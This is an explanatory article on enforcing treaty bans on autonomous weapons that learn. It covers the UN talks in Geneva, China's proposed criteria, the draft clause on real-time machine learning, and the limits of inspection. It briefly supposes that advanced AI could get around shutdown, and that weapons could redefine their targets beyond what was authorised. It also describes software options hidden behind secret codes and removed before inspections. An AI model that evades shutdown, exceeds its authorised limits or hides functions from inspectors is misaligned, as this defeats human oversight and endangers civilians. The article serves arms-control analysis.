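# Enforcing bans on autonomous weapons that learn, and the fear of losing control of them

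## What learning weapons are and what a ban would have to do

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The United Nations (UN) calls it a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), and campaigners call it a "killer robot". Governments have discussed these weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and many now want a treaty that would prohibit some and restrict the rest. Part of the debate concerns weapons that run on machine learning, a way of making software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Such software can keep changing after its makers have tested it, which raises two worries. One is that a ban may be hard to police when it applies to a file of numbers that a technician can swap in minutes. The other is that people could lose control, either of a particular weapon or of much more capable AI systems that military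 competition helps to bring about.

### Autonomous, remotely piloted, automatic

The definition above follows one that the US Department of Defense has used since 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the department classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets, not by technical sophistication. With a semi-autonomous weapon, such as some guided missiles, a person selects the target and the machine does the rest. A human-supervised weapon selects targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon needs no operator to select targets or supervise it.

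The pilot of a remotely piloted drone watches a video feed, picks out a vehicle and decides to fire. If jamming cuts the radio link, the attack usually fails, which is one reason armies put targeting software on board. The drone is semi-autonomous if the software only continues an attack on a vehicle the pilot had already marked when the link dropped, but it becomes an autonomous weapon if the software is allowed to search for a vehicle itself.

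The automatic close-in defence gun is a harder case. Warships carry such guns to shoot down incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a sailor to aim at. Once the crew switches on the automatic mode, the gun picks what to fire at, so on a literal reading it meets the definition. Unlike the weapons that worry people, it stays on the ship, it fires at a narrow class of fast objects by rules that engineers wrote by hand, and the crew can shut it off. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that critics of the American definition make a similar point about naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Weapons have been autonomous for decades, and machine learning is a newer addition. The paper's own example of an early autonomous weapon is the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s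 that flies at enemy radars and whose simple tracking makes it predictable.

On 4 September 2026 a UN expert group agreed on a working definition that covers a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that the word "capable" is broad. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, a different component may identify the target in each attack, so nobody can fix in advance which equipment makes up "the weapon". According to a United Nations transcript of the session, the group's chair said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose for which engineers designed it. The chair also said that the definition still covers a weapon when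 a commander names a class of targets and the machine chooses within it, and contrasted this with a commander who picks out one particular formation.

### Human control

Human control means that people can foresee, limit and stop what a weapon does. Every government in Geneva supports it, but they disagree about what it requires. At a meeting to prepare the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate said that humans must always remain in control. Russia's delegate also called human control important, but wanted to leave its "specific forms and methods" to each state. Türkiye, at the United Nations session a few days earlier, declined to read the agreed text as requiring constant direct control in every phase of use. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a US white paper from 2018 describes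 "appropriate" as a flexible term. Under that standard, a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to launch a weapon, without controlling it afterwards.

In practice, people control a weapon largely through mission parameters, the limits they set for its task. The expert group's earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks. Such limits can greatly reduce the risk of harm even when the software is poorly understood. For example, a drone with twenty minutes of battery over an empty stretch of sea can do little damage. The limits offer less protection over a town, where the commander also has to foresee what the software will do. The agreed text is weaker on this point than its drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*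 (2026) lists predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the terms dropped from the final version.

### How a model learns

A machine-learning model is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it. Data go in, such as the pixels of a camera image, and an answer comes out, such as the probability that the image shows a tank. The adjustable numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights and which are here called settings, determine the answer. Training starts from poor settings. The computer runs the model on examples for which the right answer is known, measures the error, nudges every setting so that the error shrinks a little, and repeats this many thousands of times. In symbols:

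$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla E(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The letter θ stands for all the model's settings. E is the error, a single number that measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones. The gradient, ∇E, contains a rate for each setting, which is how fast the error would grow if that setting increased slightly. The minus sign therefore moves each setting in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers choose the step size, η, which is a small number. If it is too small, training is slow, and if it is too large, the step overshoots.

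A gun firing at a moving vehicle has to aim ahead of it. Suppose the gun's model has one setting, *w*, and multiplies the vehicle's speed by *w* to get the lead in metres. The vehicle moves at 10 metres per second, and the correct lead turns out to be 15 metres. With *w* = 1, the model gives a lead of 10 metres, so the squared error is 25 and the gradient is 2 × 10 × (10 − 15) = −100. With a step size of 0.001, the new setting is 1 − 0.001 × (−100) = 1.1, which gives a lead of 11 metres and reduces the squared error to 16. More rounds bring *w* close to 1.5. An image-recognition network learns the same way, but it adjusts millions of settings at once, and nobody can tell from those settings what it will identify as a tank.

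This procedure reduces error on the data that people supply, but it does not guarantee accuracy on scenes unlike those data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The arithmetic is also the same in a laboratory as on board a drone. The important question for a ban is whether anyone examines the new settings before the weapon next fires.

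### Four cases of learning

That question separates four cases.

1. *A frozen model.* Engineers train the model, and its settings no longer change once the weapon is in the field.
2. *Retraining between missions.* People gather new data, update the model at a base or factory, and load the new version. During each mission the settings stay put.
3. *In-field learning of how to reach a fixed goal.* The weapon updates its own model while operating (technical papers say online or in situ learning), but only to do the same task better. The gun above, correcting its lead after each miss, is an example.
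4. *In-field learning that alters which targets the weapon attacks.* The weapon updates the part of its model that decides what counts as a target.

The weapon's behaviour, not its written instructions, determines which of the last two headings it belongs under. A drone's orders to destroy armoured vehicles may stay the same throughout its mission. But if, during flight, it changes how it identifies them, it may start firing at lorries, and it belongs under the fourth heading.

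Weapons with learned targeting software are already in use, and their models are most likely frozen. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Russian Lancet, the Turkish Kargu and the Ukrainian Saker Scout as deployed AI-enabled drones, though they describe the Lancet's autonomous targeting only as reported. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported in October that both Russia and Ukraine use AI-powered drones. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) says that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The strike on Kyiv is evidence only of autonomous guidance, which is a weaker claim than autonomous target selection. In September the Ukrainian news agency УНН gave a more cautious account in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*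 (2026) ("Without GPS and constant communication"), reporting that AI recognises targets and corrects a drone's course under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. Both accounts can be true if a few designs are more advanced than those in common use. That these models are frozen is a fairly safe inference, because a drone that destroys itself on impact has little time to learn anything, and whatever it learns is lost unless it transmits it first.

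Retraining between missions is probably in use too. Kryzhanivska describes recent daytime raids in which Russia sent dozens of jet-powered drones against Ukraine, although such drones do better at night. Analysts warn that the purpose is to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. They are inferring Russia's intentions from outside, but this would explain why the raids took place by day, and any air force with new footage and a model to improve has reason to do the same. The Pentagon requires a system to be tested again whenever machine learning or anything else changes its operating state.

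Systems that learn in the field how to reach a fixed goal have been tested, mainly in their mildest form. For example, engineers have flown aircraft whose controllers adapt in the air to wind or damage. Public reporting from 2025 and 2026 contains no clear example of a deployed weapon that learns its tactics in the field.

In-field learning that alters which targets a weapon attacks remains hypothetical, perhaps partly because the update rule needs a right answer from which to calculate an error. A gun can measure how many metres it missed by. A drone that has just hit a vehicle can't similarly check whether the vehicle was military, so it would have to learn from a stand-in, such as its own earlier guesses, and bad evidence could greatly change what it attacks. Diplomats have nonetheless covered this case with a clause on real-time machine learning in the December 2025 draft. A ban limited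 to such learning would not apply to any of the drones now flying over Ukraine. Simmons-Edler and colleagues raise the same objection to an influential definition under which a weapon counts only if it expands its abilities beyond human expectations, since most existing and near-term systems don't meet it.

### Two senses of losing control

Operational loss of control means that a particular weapon or force acts in ways its operators did not intend or cannot stop. This can happen without learning, when a frozen model misreads a scene. In a scenario from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, an AI system patrolling a border mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. The result could be a massacre or the start of a war, but the machine has limited fuel and ammunition, and people still control everything else.

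Loss of control over advanced AI means that highly capable AI systems act outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Such systems do not have to be weapons, but they would need abilities that a program for recognising tanks lacks, such as making long plans and getting around attempts at shutdown. This danger and the danger from learning weapons have different causes and would call for different remedies, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other, though people arguing about "losing control of killer robots" often confuse the two.

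### What the law already requires of an attack

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to anyone who uses an autonomous weapon. The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions in attack require the people planning it to check the target, choose means that spare civilians where they can, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. These duties fall on people, not machines, and whether an attack is lawful can change with the circumstances. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then goes back to carrying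 civilians before the strike. Whoever launches a weapon must therefore be able to anticipate and limit its effects in the circumstances of the attack, which is harder if the weapon's settings can change after launch. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, reports that states agree this law covers autonomous weapons but differ on how it applies and whether it is sufficient. Supporters of a treaty argue that the law's principles date from a time when only humans made these judgments.

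### The forum and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, which has met since 2017. The CCW decides by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. It has 128 parties, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. Human Rights Watch reported that 70 parties, a majority, supported negotiations on binding rules in September 2026. In November the review conference still failed to open treaty negotiations because Russia refused the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on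 AI weapons* (2026). The consensus rule also shapes the texts that do pass, since the least willing party must accept every sentence. In the CCW's favour, the states that build the weapons take part in the talks, and a protocol could be adopted there only if none of them objected.

### Verification and enforcement

Even if the parties agreed on a ban, they would still have to find out whether others were keeping to it and respond to those that were not.

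*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) explains that UN bodies define verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. Computer scientists use the same word for checking that software behaves as expected, but a weapon can work exactly as its designers meant and still breach a treaty. No method of verification detects every breach. The usual standard comes from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who considered verification good enough if one side would detect any militarily significant breach by the other in time to respond effectively, and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation".

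Nitze's standard depends on both the size of a breach and the time it takes to notice one. Learning weapons make timely detection difficult. A missile silo takes months to dig and shows up on satellite images, whereas enabling in-field learning on a drone could be a software change, and software, as Mittelsteadt notes, leaves no obvious outward mark. A state might load the forbidden version the night before an offensive. Size helps inspectors somewhat, because one illicit drone would not alter a war, and a state that wanted ten thousand would have to test them and train crews to use them, which is harder to hide. Mittelsteadt adds that even checks too weak to meet the standard can do some good if a state considering cheating cannot be sure of getting away with it.

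Enforcement means any action to prevent, stop or punish a breach. Other states can impose sanctions or withdraw from their own obligations, and a state can use its own law to prosecute an officer or forbid a manufacturer to sell. A ban needs verification to establish that a breach has occurred and enforcement to act on that evidence. The December 2025 draft relies on states to police themselves. Each would have to suppress violations by people under its jurisdiction and investigate incidents internally, with no provision for outside inspectors. Türkiye went further in September, stating for the record that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data. An inspector trying to tell a frozen model from one that learns in the field would ask for the source code first.

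## What the proposed rules would prohibit

Whether an inspector needs the source code depends on the wording of the rule. If the rule forbids learning in the field, the software is the main evidence. If it forbids weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, the evidence is mostly what the commander knew about the weapon and where the commander sent it. A rule that covers only weapons no army would want, which is close to what China has proposed, needs little checking because hardly anyone would break it.

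### China's five traits

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) sorts autonomous weapons into two categories. States would prohibit the unacceptable ones and regulate the acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has these basic characteristics:

1. *Lethality.* It carries enough explosive charge, or some other means, to kill.
2. *Autonomy.* No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
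3. *Impossibility of termination.* Once it has started, nobody has any way to stop it.
4. *Indiscriminate killing.* It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. *Evolution.* It learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities further than people expected.

The list had already appeared in a Chinese position paper of April 2018, which Kania (2018) examined that month in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The treaty China suggests would ban only weapons with all five traits, so it would not cover a weapon that learns, the fifth trait, but lacks one of the others. Any lethal weapon has the first trait. The other four can each be present or absent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the ban would apply to only one of them.

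A weapon can easily avoid having that combination of traits. A working abort switch removes the third, and software designed to target only tanks removes the fourth, even if it makes many mistakes. A weapon could therefore learn without limit, change its own targets and remain outside the ban because it has an abort switch. The ban would cover only machines that attack anything they meet and that their owners can't turn off. Commanders would have little use for such a weapon, since it would be as dangerous to friendly troops as to the enemy, and the principle of distinction already makes it illegal.

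In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako also reads the five traits as cumulative, and finds that China kept to them through the expert group's 2025 sessions. He argues that the threshold leaves out a wide range of emerging weapons, many of which China is developing, and that these could still break the law by failing to distinguish civilians from combatants. Kania suggested in 2018 that a ban this narrow might implicitly legitimise everything outside it. She contrasted its definition with one in a 2011 dictionary of Chinese military terms, which defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. A dictionary entry serves a different purpose from a treaty definition, but this one shows that broader wording was available.

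Chinese delegates to the expert group have told interviewers that they don't regard the definition as narrow, because technology is moving so fast that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in a country as advanced as the United States. Their argument has some merit, since a ban on a weapon that nobody yet has can be worthwhile. States adopted China's suggested model, the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, in 1995, before armies had put such lasers into general use. But the argument addresses only the second trait, the lack of human oversight. A weapon with no oversight might still be able to distinguish a tank from a bus, or have a working abort switch, and then the ban would not apply to it, however advanced it was.

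China's two categories, acceptable and unacceptable weapons, also leave a gap. An acceptable weapon is always under human control, and people can suspend it at any time. A drone that has lost its radio link, searches for armoured vehicles by itself and no longer responds to a recall would fit neither category. It is not unacceptable, because it discriminates between targets, but nobody can suspend it, as an acceptable weapon requires. Most of the weapons people argue about would presumably fall into this gap. China would let each state decide its own measures for the weapons that states regulate.

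Evolution would be hard to verify even if a separate rule covered it. Verification would require knowing what people had expected the weapon to learn, and a developer could record expectations too broad for the weapon to exceed. The Chinese paper encourages more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. Under the rule as proposed, a state accused of owning such a weapon could clear itself by demonstrating the abort switch, without disclosing any code.

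### The machine-learning clause

The draft of 18 December 2025 from the GGE on LAWS addresses learning much more directly. Its third part lists measures states should use to ensure human judgement and control. Under paragraph 7(C), they should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

The clause prohibits a weapon from changing its mission parameters, and the word "including" makes machine learning only one example of how it might do so. A drone would breach the clause by adding lorries to its target list in mid-flight, whether it learned to attack them or followed a hand-written program. Learning in the field would not breach the clause if it left the mission parameters unchanged.

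"Parameters" appears to mean limits on the mission, such as its area and duration, because the item just before it concerns those limits. Engineers may read the word as a model's settings, which is their usual meaning. On that reading every update would change a parameter, and the clause would outlaw a gun that corrects its own aim. The word "cannot" requires a state to show that its weapons are unable to change their parameters. If the rule said *shall not*, the state could instead point to its orders and to a record of good behaviour. It's debatable whether learning code that a technician has merely switched off would satisfy "cannot".

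Another difficulty is what counts as "the system". The December draft described it as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components, while the report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 has components "operating together". The chair said that the meaning was the same, but Aurel Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, doubts it. A weather station may feed data to a missile battery that could fire without it. Sari argues that the station is not functionally integrated with the battery, but that the two might well be operating together. This matters for learning because the computer that learns may be far from the weapon. For example, a server behind the lines might retrain a recognition model every hour and transmit it to drones in the air without anyone checking the result. The December clause covers only modification "by the system", so it may not apply if the server is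 considered separate from the system, whereas if the server is part of it, the system has modified itself.

The group revised its text several times before the final session, and the UN's disarmament office lists versions dated 5 June and 7 July (UNODA, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) took the clause in the draft before that session to ensure that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters, and urged states to keep it. By 1 September, the clause said that mission parameters could not be "substantially" modified unless a human executed or authorised the change. The chair had also removed the words "while active in an operational context", so the clause appeared to cover changes that a system makes to itself between missions as well.

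According to the transcript of that afternoon's session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), several governments wanted the clause changed, for quite different reasons. The speakers argued about the human, and none of them mentioned machine learning.

Israel wanted to delete the requirement that a human execute or authorise a change, and to prohibit modifications only when made "in a way that would violate IHL" (international humanitarian law). Its delegate argued that a system may lawfully update itself without real-time human involvement, within legal and technical limits that people set beforehand. China's delegate worried that the clause would fix a weapon's parameters after activation, lead to constant human control throughout an operation, and prevent humans from giving a weapon reliable authorisation. China also lists "evolution" as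 a mark of an unacceptable weapon, but this is consistent with its delegate's position because it objects to evolution only in combination with the other four traits. The American delegate called the clause problematic in both practice and law, and offered no alternative wording.

Belgium thought the clause too weak because it let any human approve a substantial change proposed by a weapon, even someone working for the manufacturer. Belgium wanted the approval to come from someone operating the system. The United Arab Emirates supported the clause as drafted because it kept substantial changes under human control. Denmark welcomed the shorter text.

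Israel's amendment would have changed the evidence an investigator needs. Under the chair's wording, an investigator can check a reliable log to see whether a human approved the change. Under Israel's, the investigator would have to reconstruct the attack to decide whether the change led to a violation of the law. A weapon that gave itself new targets would comply as long as those targets were lawful.

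On 3 September the chair replaced "substantially" with "material" because he considered the older word unhelpfully ambiguous. According to the United Nations transcript, he described the other edits to the clause as mainly stylistic. "Material" is not very precise either, but lawyers tend to use it for facts that would affect a decision. That would at least direct attention to the consequences of a change rather than its size.

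The clause became paragraph 36(d) of the adopted report. Before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that 36(d) still allows a weapon to act on its own within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", and mentioned self-protection and navigation in particular. Nobody at that session contradicted her. On the usual meaning of the words, she was right that a weapon acting within its limits has not modified them. A more troublesome reading is that a human could authorise the modifications themselves in advance, by approving before launch whatever the weapon later learns. The December wording, "without human intervention", suggests that somebody steps in at the time, whereas "authorised" does not. If blanket approval counts, the clause would forbid very little. Belgium's amendment would have dealt with a remote approver, but not with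 a commander who approves everything in advance.

It is also unclear how binding the clause would be. Norway's delegate praised the opening words of the list for making its items neither mandatory nor optional. Israel saw the list as practical tools for particular circumstances, and Australia could not accept wording that required the measures in every case. The ICRC's delegate considered the measures a minimum for every autonomous weapon. The review conference in November did not settle the matter. Løvold reports that states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open.

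### Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) puts more weight on another paragraph, also in the December draft. It prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack, as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The paragraph does not mention learning, so a weapon with a frozen model fails this test if its crew does not know how it will behave among apartment blocks, while a weapon that learns can pass if its commander has confined it so tightly that nothing it learns could do much harm.

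At the September session, the ICRC's delegate explained that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Singapore's delegate added that anticipation does not mean perfect prediction, and that the law judges a weapon by its normal or expected use. The United States disliked the machine-learning clause, but it too regarded some assessment of anticipated effects as necessary in every attack. This is a considerable advantage for the effects rule, because the states most likely to build learning weapons already accept much of it.

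The rule's weakness is that a weapon's legality can change with where it goes and what its crew understands about it, so an inspector cannot tell whether a drone is legal by examining it in a depot. The ICRC's paper also paired the rule with requirements for predictability and traceability that the final report no longer contains.

The ICRC thinks the effects rule is not enough and proposes two further, simpler rules. One would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that target people, including any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not seriously risk breaking the law, because it might kill people who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would get hold of these weapons. The other rule would allow autonomous weapons to target only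 objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Objects that are military objectives only because of their location, purpose or use, like the bus carrying soldiers, can lose that status before the weapon arrives. The December draft included a version of this restriction, but the chair's team had removed it by the summer.

Both proposals apply to frozen and learning weapons, and both give inspectors more concrete signs to look for. A recognition model with a category for "person", or a training set full of pictures of soldiers on foot, would be evidence of an anti-personnel weapon. Russia told the United Nations preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for any additional restrictions or prohibitions.

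### Definitions based on behaviour

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would draw the boundary by what the software does. They single out autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, whether or not the model keeps learning, and define the class by the risks this behaviour brings: unexpected escalation, poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings, and the erosion of human oversight. Their definition would include most of the AI-guided drones that China's definition would leave out, but an old radar-seeking drone with simple, predictable tracking could fall outside it.

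The definition only marks out the weapons that need special rules, and states would still have to decide which of these to ban. The approach also requires more evidence than the expert group's own characterisation, which depends on what a system can do and so can be proved by one successful demonstration. Poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings is a matter of degree, and an inspector would need many trials, in surroundings that the builders had not prepared for, to establish it.

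### Four kinds of learning under five wordings

In the table below, "no ban" means only that the rule does not forbid the weapon. The general law on attacks still applies in every case.

| Wording | Frozen model | Retraining between missions | In-field learning, fixed goal | In-field learning that alters targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 | No ban | No ban | No ban | Ban only if the weapon also has the other four traits |
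| Draft clause, December 2025 | No ban | No ban | Probably no ban | Ban if the change is significant and no human intervenes |
| Redrafted clause, September 2026 | No ban | No ban | Probably no ban | Ban if the change is material and no human executed or authorised it |
| ICRC, effects rule | Depends on the attack | Depends on the attack | Depends on the attack | Ban likely |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Definition applies | Definition applies | Definition applies if AI does the targeting | Definition applies |

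The machine-learning clause does not cover retraining between missions, because people make the change. The December draft instead called for a legal review of modifications that significantly affect targeting. But an automated process at the base that gathered footage, retrained the model and loaded it overnight, with nobody checking, might well breach the clause, because the chair struck out the words "while active in an operational context".

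In the last column, the effects rule would probably ban the weapon because a commander can hardly foresee the effects of a weapon that may redefine its own targets. The commander might foresee them well enough in some cases, such as over a stretch of sea that is empty except for one enemy warship.

The hardest word in the table to interpret is "significant". Suppose a drone's model gives each vehicle a score between 0 and 1 for being armoured, and the drone attacks anything that scores 0.9 or more. At launch, tanks score about 0.97 and a certain kind of lorry scores 0.60. During the flight, the model updates itself using its own guesses, and the lorry's score gradually rises to 0.92. The drone now attacks these lorries, even though its orders still specify "armoured vehicles" and the threshold is still 0.9.

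Counting how many settings moved, or how far, would not reveal this. A better measure is to run the old and new versions on the same test scenes and compare their decisions:

$$D = \frac{\text{number of scenes in which the decision changes}}{\text{total number of scenes}}$$

If the decision changes in 40 scenes out of 10,000, *D* is 0.4 per cent. In all 40, the new version might correctly ignore a burnt-out tank that the old one would have attacked, or it might attack ambulances that the old one would have spared. No threshold for *D* can distinguish these cases, so whoever applies the clause also has to check which decisions changed, after choosing test scenes that could reveal the important mistakes.

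The second hard question is whether better aim counts as a changed parameter. A gun that learns to aim 11 metres ahead of a vehicle instead of 10 has changed nothing on the usual list of mission parameters. But suppose the gun holds its fire when it expects to miss, and an hour of practice extends the range at which it engages vehicles from one kilometre to two. It now covers four times as much ground. If the commander had marked a permitted zone on the map, that limit still holds. But if the commander was relying on the gun's poor aim to keep its fire away from a village 1.5 kilometres off, learning has changed the real limit of the mission without changing any written one. This is a reason to require commanders to write the limits down.

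### Optimising a method or modifying a goal

Israel's amendment and Türkiye's reading both rely on the intuition that it is acceptable for a machine to get better at what people told it to do, but not to decide to do something else. This distinction between optimising a method and modifying a goal works well for the gun's aim, or for a drone that learns to fly in a crosswind, but it fails in other cases.

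A drone ordered to destroy a radar may learn that the radar stops working whenever its electricity supply fails, and so attack the power station. In planning terms this is a change of method, but nobody authorised an attack on the power station, which may also supply a hospital. A change of method is also a change of targets whenever the new method involves attacking something else.

Recognition is a harder case because the drone has no separate goal to keep fixed. It has only a model that gives high scores to some images and low scores to others, without the commander's idea of an armoured vehicle. An update can make the model better at finding armoured vehicles, or it can change what the model treats as one. Both are the same kind of operation on the same numbers, and only someone who independently knows what is in the scene can tell which has happened.

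Self-protection, which Türkiye mentioned, is also doubtful. Dodging a missile is a method, but a drone that fires at whatever threatens it, and learns from experience what a threat looks like, is acquiring targets, even if the function is called defensive. Türkiye limited its reading to functions within authorised parameters, which helps only if those parameters state what the weapon may fire at to defend itself.

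A workable version of the distinction would ignore what the machine is trying to do and compare its possible attacks with the authorised ones. Write *A* for the set of attacks that the mission parameters allow, and *B* for the set that the weapon would carry out with its present settings. Learning is harmless to the mission's limits as long as

$$B_{\text{after learning}} \subseteq A$$

that is, as long as every attack the weapon might now make is one that people had allowed. The weapon may choose differently within *A* but may not leave it.

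Engineers can enforce limits on most mission parameters with ordinary software that never learns. A clock can end the mission after an hour, a counter can stop the weapon after three attacks, and a coordinate check can keep it inside a set area unless its navigation is jammed. An inspector could examine these few lines of code without understanding the model that learns. Limits on the type of target are harder to enforce, because the weapon has to use its recognition model to check whether an object is an armoured vehicle, and learning may have changed that model. It would help to keep a second, frozen model on board and let the weapon fire only when both models identify a permitted target. Learning could then make the weapon more cautious or more accurate, but it could not add a target that the frozen model would have rejected.

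The chair's text of 1 September dropped the number of engagements from the list of limits. The ICRC, Nigeria and Norway, among others, wanted it restored. Norway argued that a cap on attacks before someone has to authorise more is a very practical way to keep the outcome in line with what the commander intended. Such a cap is also among the easiest limits to check.

Any rule that focuses on changes to the model would also miss a weapon that keeps its settings frozen but acts on what it has recorded. If a drone stores the positions of vehicles it has seen near a headquarters, and its fixed program ranks targets by how often they appear there, its choices will shift during the mission even though its settings have not changed. Specialists would have to decide whether that is "real-time machine learning", but a rule about mission parameters or effects can be applied without settling that question.

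### Using, making and keeping

The proposed rules also differ in which acts they forbid. In April 2018, China called for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons but specified that the ban would cover only their use. Kania notes that on the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two actions were consistent, because a ban on use alone still allows a state to develop and stockpile the weapons.

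The December 2025 draft went further and would have barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. States could have kept the minimum number necessary for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have had to destroy these when they no longer needed them. The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September 2026. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria, Belgium and Brazil said they regretted the removal.

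A ban on possession is much easier to verify than a ban on use alone. Inspectors can check for banned weapons in peacetime, at a factory or depot, where they have time to take a drone apart. Breaches of a ban on use happen over a battlefield, and the weapon has often exploded before anyone can inspect it.

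## Inspecting a weapon before it is used

An inspector in a depot can open a drone's casing, photograph its circuit boards and, if the owner agrees, copy its memory, but this may not show how the drone attacks. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024) explains that the same weapon can attack under the control of a remote operator or its own computer, and that only the software differs. Most proposals would allow the remotely piloted version and ban or restrict the autonomous one, so the inspector has to tell apart two machines that may be physically identical.

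Some weapons are built to operate either with or without human control. *Machine Learning-Powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control* (Lueck, 2019) describes the Super Aegis II, a gun turret that can find, track and fire at targets without human help. Customers feared that it would make mistakes on its own, so its degree of autonomy is now adjustable. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) had warned that converting a weapon to full autonomy could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". This also complicates export controls, because a manufacturer could legally export a remotely piloted drone and the buyer could change the software after delivery, as the aviation news site FlightGlobal notes.

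The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. So inspectors could tell them apart, experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, and they know of no comparable measurement that would reveal harmful behaviour by an AI system in advance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reaches much the same conclusion, because nuclear inspectors have never had to judge compliance from a limited look at source code or a trained model.

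### Why reading the software is not enough

In principle, inspectors could read the program that controls the weapon. Altmann expects armed forces to reject this as much too intrusive.

The program is also hard to read. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions. According to Lueck, this step destroys information about the program, so an inspector who has only the finished drone must reconstruct the source code, which is slow and difficult. A learned model is even harder to read, because even its developers have only a long list of numbers. Researchers are trying to translate such models into concepts that people understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

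The inspector also has to prove that something is absent. Gubrud and Altmann call it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option. Suppose a drone switches to autonomous attack only when it receives a secret code of 64 binary digits. There are 2⁶⁴ such codes, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and an inspector who tried a million every second would need nearly 600,000 years to try them all. Testing the drone would therefore almost certainly miss the autonomous option. Reading the program might reveal it, if the inspector found the few lines that check for the code.

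Even a thorough inspection would soon be out of date. Altmann points out that the owner could quickly upload modified software afterwards, and Lueck adds that an owner could remove a forbidden function just for the visit. Armed forces already have good reasons to make such changes easy. Israel, for example, can add its own applications to its F-35 fighters without changing the aircraft's central software.

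Cooperation could help with some of these obstacles more than others. A government could drop its objection to intrusive inspections and hand over the source code to make the program easier to read. But even if the owner hid nothing, software uploaded after the inspection would invalidate its findings. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Altmann quotes, considered arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it also recommended looking for technical means to verify future agreements.

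### Looking for AI chips

In 2021, Mittelsteadt proposed several ways to check whether a machine contains AI and, if so, which functions the AI can control. This is a narrower question than whether a weapon is legal. He presents his proposals as possibilities for engineers to work on, not as methods that anyone has proved on weapons.

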